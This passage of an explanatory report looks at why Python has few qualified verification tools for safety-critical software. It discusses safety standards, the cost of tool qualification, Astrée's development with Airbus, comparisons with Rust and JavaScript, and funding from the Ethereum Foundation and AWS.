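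## What safety standards require, and who pays for verification tools

Rewriting braking logic in C makes certification easier, because assessors know C and its tools well. Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that Python tools are scarce because safety engineers avoid languages like Python and nobody had an incentive to build analysers for them.

### What the standards ask of a language

ISO 26262 covers road vehicles, IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and DO-178C covers software in aircraft. None of them bans Python.

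IEC 61508 comes closest to ranking languages. Its guidance advises against plain C at the two strictest of its four safety levels, but highly recommends C at all four if the team keeps to a subset of the language, follows a coding standard and uses static analysis tools. The guidance doesn't list Python. C's acceptance therefore depends partly on the kind of tools that Python lacks.

ISO 26262 sets criteria that apply to any language. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium's *ISO 26262 vs. Rust Gap Analysis* (2026) goes through them for Rust, a newer language that competes with C. Python's record on the same criteria is mixed:

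| ISO 26262 asks for | Python |
|---|---|
| An unambiguous and comprehensible definition | The manual is incomplete, and CPython settles doubtful cases |
| Modularity, abstraction and encapsulation | Has modules and classes, but outside code can change most objects |
| Structured constructs | Yes |
| A language subset | No generally accepted one |
| Strong typing | Mostly at run time, with partial checks beforehand |
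| No dynamic objects, or a test when the program creates them | Nearly every value is a dynamic object |
| No implicit type conversions | Few, such as from integers to floating-point numbers |
| No hidden data flow or control flow | Operators, decorators and exceptions can hide both |

ISO 26262 doesn't rate Python, so the right-hand column is a judgement based on how the language behaves. A shortfall need not rule a language out, because a team may depart from a requirement if it gives a sound technical rationale. For example, ISO 26262 calls for functions with a single exit, but Rust programmers routinely return early. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium expects that an assessor may accept this with a justification. A Python team would find it harder to justify dynamic objects, because it would have to show that the program never runs out of memory while creating them.

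DO-178C doesn't prescribe a language either. Prat and colleagues explain that the standard allows implicit type conversions if they are "safe and the implications understood", and that a supplement, DO-332, adds rules for object-oriented programs. The larger problem is the interpreter, which would run on the aircraft with the script and so need certification too. The survey *ESBMC* cites an industry estimate of about $100 per line of code at the most demanding level. CPython contains more than 300,000 lines of C, so certifying all of it at that rate would cost over $30 million. A team could remove parts it didn't need, and certification costs less for less critical functions, but a small C program needs no interpreter.

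Python is therefore hard to justify under these standards, though not forbidden. Safety engineers' preferences also partly reflect history. Prat and colleagues cite 1991 advice recommending ISO Pascal, Ada, Modula-2, CORAL 66, structured assembly language and C. Of these, they consider only C a typical choice today, which understates Ada's role in aviation. They attribute the success of C and C++ to direct hardware access, low memory use, speed, the existence of safe compilers and a long record in critical systems, which a language new to the field can't have, however good it is.

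### Coding rules for Python

The MISRA C rules help both programmers and the designers of analysers. If a rule bans a feature and a checker enforces the ban, an analyser no longer has to handle that feature precisely.

MISRA publishes guidelines for C and C++ but has none for Python. PEP 8, Python's official style guide, deals mainly with layout and naming. The nearest thing to an international safety document for Python is ISO/IEC 24772, a catalogue of weaknesses in programming languages. Its 2013 edition had an annex on Python, and the committee later assigned Python its own part, ISO/IEC 24772-4. For each weakness, the catalogue explains whether a language has it and advises programmers on how to avoid it.

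This advice is useful for training programmers and drafting a company's own rules. But an analyser can't assume that classes never change at run time just because programmers are advised to be careful when changing them. It would need an enforced subset of Python that rules out such changes, and the existing subsets serve other purposes. Instagram designed Static Python for speed, and the subset proposed for Ethereum bans floating-point numbers.

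### Training code under the newer standards

Python is most common in model training, which the older standards hardly address. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains how the work is divided between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024.

Their example is an electric motor whose controller needs the rotor's angle, which a neural network estimates in place of the usual position sensor. Ordinary code first converts three-phase current and voltage measurements into two-dimensional form. The network uses the converted values to estimate the sine and cosine of the angle, which the controller uses to regulate the motor. ISO 26262 governs the conversion code and the platform that runs the network, and prescribes methods such as coding guidelines and static analysis. ISO/PAS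 8800 covers the choice of training data, the training, and the evidence that the network is good enough.

A training script doesn't run in the motor or the car, so it doesn't have to meet the rules for vehicle software. ISO/PAS 8800 instead addresses the risk of faulty training tools in a clause on confidence in AI frameworks and development tools. A team can build that confidence by testing a tool and checking its results, without formally analysing its Python source, so the clause creates little demand for Python verifiers.

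The equivalent standard in aviation is ARP6983/ED-324, which the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting since 2019. The drafts separate developing a trained model from implementing it on the aircraft, and the implementation falls under existing standards such as DO-178C. If that separation holds, developers can use Python to train models without running it on the aircraft, and airworthiness authorities will have little reason to ask for a certified Python interpreter.

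### Why a research verifier does not qualify

Tool qualification is the evidence a safety standard requires before a team may rely on a tool's output. Suppose a team uses Nagini to prove that `limit` never returns a speed above the maximum, and then drops the tests for that property. If a bug in Nagini causes it to accept a false proof, the team has no tests to catch the error. The team must therefore either show that Nagini is trustworthy for this purpose or check its results in another way, which removes much of the benefit of using Nagini.

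DO-330 contains the rules for aircraft. According to *ESBMC*, a developer needs a document that defines what the tool does and the limits of its coverage, a plan for verifying the tool, and a process for reporting and resolving anomalies. The developer also needs version control strict enough to ensure that engineers use the qualified release.

Research groups seldom produce qualification documents, and their tools change too quickly for qualification. Every release of ESBMC that changes its capabilities might need to be qualified again. The survey recommends qualifying a version with a fixed set of features and continuing development separately, as AbsInt does for Astrée and AdaCore does for its Ada compiler, GNAT Pro. Somebody then has to maintain the fixed version for decades, which probably requires a company.

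A fixed verifier for Python would also tie its users to an old version of the language. CPython's developers support each release for about five years, far less than the life of an aircraft. The vendor would have to maintain an old interpreter along with the verifier, or requalify the verifier for newer releases.

Type checkers and linters largely avoid the need for tool qualification because programmers use them to find faults. If a programmer fixes an error that Mypy reports, nobody has relied on Mypy to find every error. The main advantage of a sound verifier is that a clean result rules out the kinds of error it checks for, but a safety team can use that result as safety evidence only after qualifying the tool. This helps explain why Python has several well-funded type checkers and no commercial equivalent of Astrée.

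The standards don't create much demand for sound analysers, even for C code. ISO 26262 highly recommends ordinary static code analysis at all four of its safety levels, but recommends abstract interpretation less strongly. A carmaker can often comply without a tool like Astrée, so a vendor has to persuade customers that the tool saves money or finds faults that cheaper ones miss.

### How Airbus helped to create Astrée

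Airbus already had a reason to want such a tool. Mauborgne's *ASTRÉE* lists what the company learned from evaluating existing tools. Its programs had no formal specifications, but an analyser could still check implicit ones, such as the absence of run-time errors. Ordinary bug finders were of little use because the software already contained very few bugs. The tool had to handle floating-point numbers, and Airbus couldn't hire highly educated specialists to operate it or spend time on many false alarms.

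Airbus, academic researchers and the companies AbsInt and Polyspace took part in the European project Daedalus. Patrick Cousot, a co-inventor of abstract interpretation, argued that researchers could make an analyser faster and more precise by specialising it for one class of programs. Work on the static analyser Astrée began informally in December 2001. According to *L'Analyseur Statique ASTRÉE* (Cousot, 2006), the French research project behind it ran from December 2002 to March 2006.

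According to ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the analyser first achieved zero false alarms on the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340. Cousot's web page *Astrée* adds that ENS, the Paris university where the work began, and the French research organisation CNRS later licensed the tool to AbsInt, which developed it much further. Public funding continued, and Delmas's *INS* describes a French grant of €517,939 to Airbus and ENS for AstréeA, an extension for programs whose processes interact.

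Demand from aviation mattered. Airbus supplied real programs and clear requirements during development, governments paid for much of the research, and a company took over the resulting product.

Mopsa is a useful comparison with Astrée because Antoine Miné worked on both analysers. Mopsa also had expert developers and a public grant, but it had no customer like Airbus, with certified Python programs to check and a reason to keep the tool working. Its language was also harder to analyse. Airbus's C code followed restrictive production rules before Astrée existed, whereas Mopsa had to handle ordinary Python. Because the projects differed in both demand and difficulty, comparing them can't show which mattered more.

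### Rust and JavaScript

Rust has gaps in its verification tools too, and dynamic typing can't explain them because Rust is statically typed. Vendors sell Rust compilers qualified for ASIL D, the strictest automotive safety level, but the Safety-Critical Rust Consortium reports that Rust has no support from abstract-interpretation tools like Polyspace or Astrée. It also lists verifiers such as Kani and Creusot as unqualified.

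Part of the explanation may be that Rust needs such tools less, since its compiler prevents many of the memory errors that Astrée looks for in C. Rust is also young, and suppliers need time to respond to demand. Its progress shows that they can work to meet a standard's requirements once they see a market. ISO 26262 calls for an unambiguous language definition, and Rust had no official specification when Ferrous Systems set out to write one for its qualified compiler, Ferrocene. A company could in principle do the same for a subset of Python.

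Ease of analysis seems to matter too. The *Programme* (2026) of ETAPS, a leading European software conference, lists twenty talks in its Rust sessions, many of them about verification. Rust has far fewer users than Python, so if market size alone attracted researchers, Python should have drawn much more of this work.

JavaScript is dynamically typed like Python, but it has a market for verification tools. Monat and colleagues note that JavaScript programmers use `eval` more than Python programmers do. Competing companies build browsers that must all run the same pages, so they need an agreed definition of the language, the ECMAScript standard. It sets out most operations as numbered steps, which researchers can translate into mathematics fairly directly. In 2015, Daejun Park, Andrei Ștefănescu and Grigore Roșu published KJS, a formal semantics for the version of the standard then in common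 use. KJS passed all 2,782 official tests for the core language. None of the Python definitions that Köhl compared came close to that coverage.

A dynamic language can therefore have a nearly complete formal definition if enough people need it and somebody maintains a precise standard. Yet JavaScript has no widely used equivalent of Astrée, which can prove whole C programs free of run-time errors. This may reflect weak demand for proofs as well as the difficulty of the language, since browser companies mostly wanted speed and security. ESBMC supports Python but not JavaScript, which suggests that a tool's development also depends on who happens to fund it.

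### What attracts money now

ESBMC's developers list seven grants in which the tool plays a main part. The disclosed amounts total £9.35 million plus €4.98 million, but they cover whole projects with several partners, so the developers received only part of the money. Most of the grants concern security, including one of £5.8 million for a project on online commerce and one of €4.98 million for a project on connected devices.

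Only one of the seven is specifically for Python. The Ethereum Foundation paid an undisclosed amount in 2023 and 2024 to have its Python specification verified. *ESBMC* reports that the specification's maintainers confirmed and corrected the fault in the square root function. By March 2024, people had committed more than $115 billion of cryptocurrency to the system the specification describes. A mistake could be very expensive, so the foundation had a reason to pay for a Python verifier even though no safety standard required one.

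Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a different reason to fund verification tools. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of AWS argue that testing is no longer enough when AI agents "move money, approve claims and operate critical infrastructure", and announce the largest donation in the Lean FRO's history. Cook says Strata lets AWS verify code that agents write and run on their own. AWS sells services for AI agents, so the announcement is partly marketing, but the donation is evidence that the company expects proofs to be worth paying for.

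Demand for tools that check scripts written by AI agents doesn't depend on Python being used in certified systems. An agent may write a new script every few minutes, and no engineer can review them all. The resulting tools may suit short scripts that call cloud services better than a braking controller, but safety engineers could reuse parts of them, such as a formal model of Python.

Researchers also compete for recognition. The SV-COMP competition gives them a shared set of programs with known answers. During a training phase, the organisers run each tool repeatedly and publish the results, so its developers can fix errors before the final evaluation. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report these figures for 2026:

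| Language | Verifiers | Verification tasks |
|---|---|---|
| C | 61 | 36,402 |
| Java | 11 | 1,731 |
| SV-LIB, a new format for verification tasks | 3 | 254 |
| Python | None | None |

Huawei also offered €5,000 in prizes for a category of concurrent C programs. The competition may soon include Python, as the ETAPS programme includes a talk by Monat on a Python subtrack for SV-COMP 2027. The subtrack would give Python verifiers a public test that their developers didn't design.

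Beyer and Strejček also say a clear formal semantics is "painfully missing" for C and Java. Those languages still have dozens of tools, so Python's lack of a formal semantics can't by itself explain why it has so few. But C and Java have detailed written standards, which make it easier for developers to agree on the right answer to a test.

### A circle of missing tools and missing customers

Safety teams can seldom justify using Python in a critical function without qualified tools, and vendors don't build those tools because they would have few customers until Python is used in such functions. C once had the same problem, which Airbus helped to solve because it already had C programs and couldn't tolerate errors in them.

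Orvalho and Kwiatkowska instead attribute the shortage to Python's inherent complexity and the verbose, low-level output of existing translators such as Cython, according to a summary of a talk Orvalho gave in January 2026. This is compatible with the circle, because if Python is harder to analyse, a verifier costs more to build and a vendor needs more customers to recover the cost.

The results so far suggest that both a lack of funding and technical difficulty limit Python verifiers. The Ethereum Foundation's grant supported a tool that found a real fault, and AWS's engineers have built a working front end, but both tools cover only part of the language and sometimes model it wrongly. Some gaps, such as missing library functions, mainly need more labour. Others, such as shared lists in Strata, require a different model of memory, which makes proofs harder.

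A fairer test would be to fund a qualified verifier for a restricted, fully annotated subset of Python and try it on the control logic of a real vehicle. If engineers could use it with few false alarms, that would suggest the main obstacle is a lack of incentive. Nobody has published such an experiment. Carmakers have little reason to pay for one, because they can already export the trained network and write the control logic in C, which has qualified analysers.
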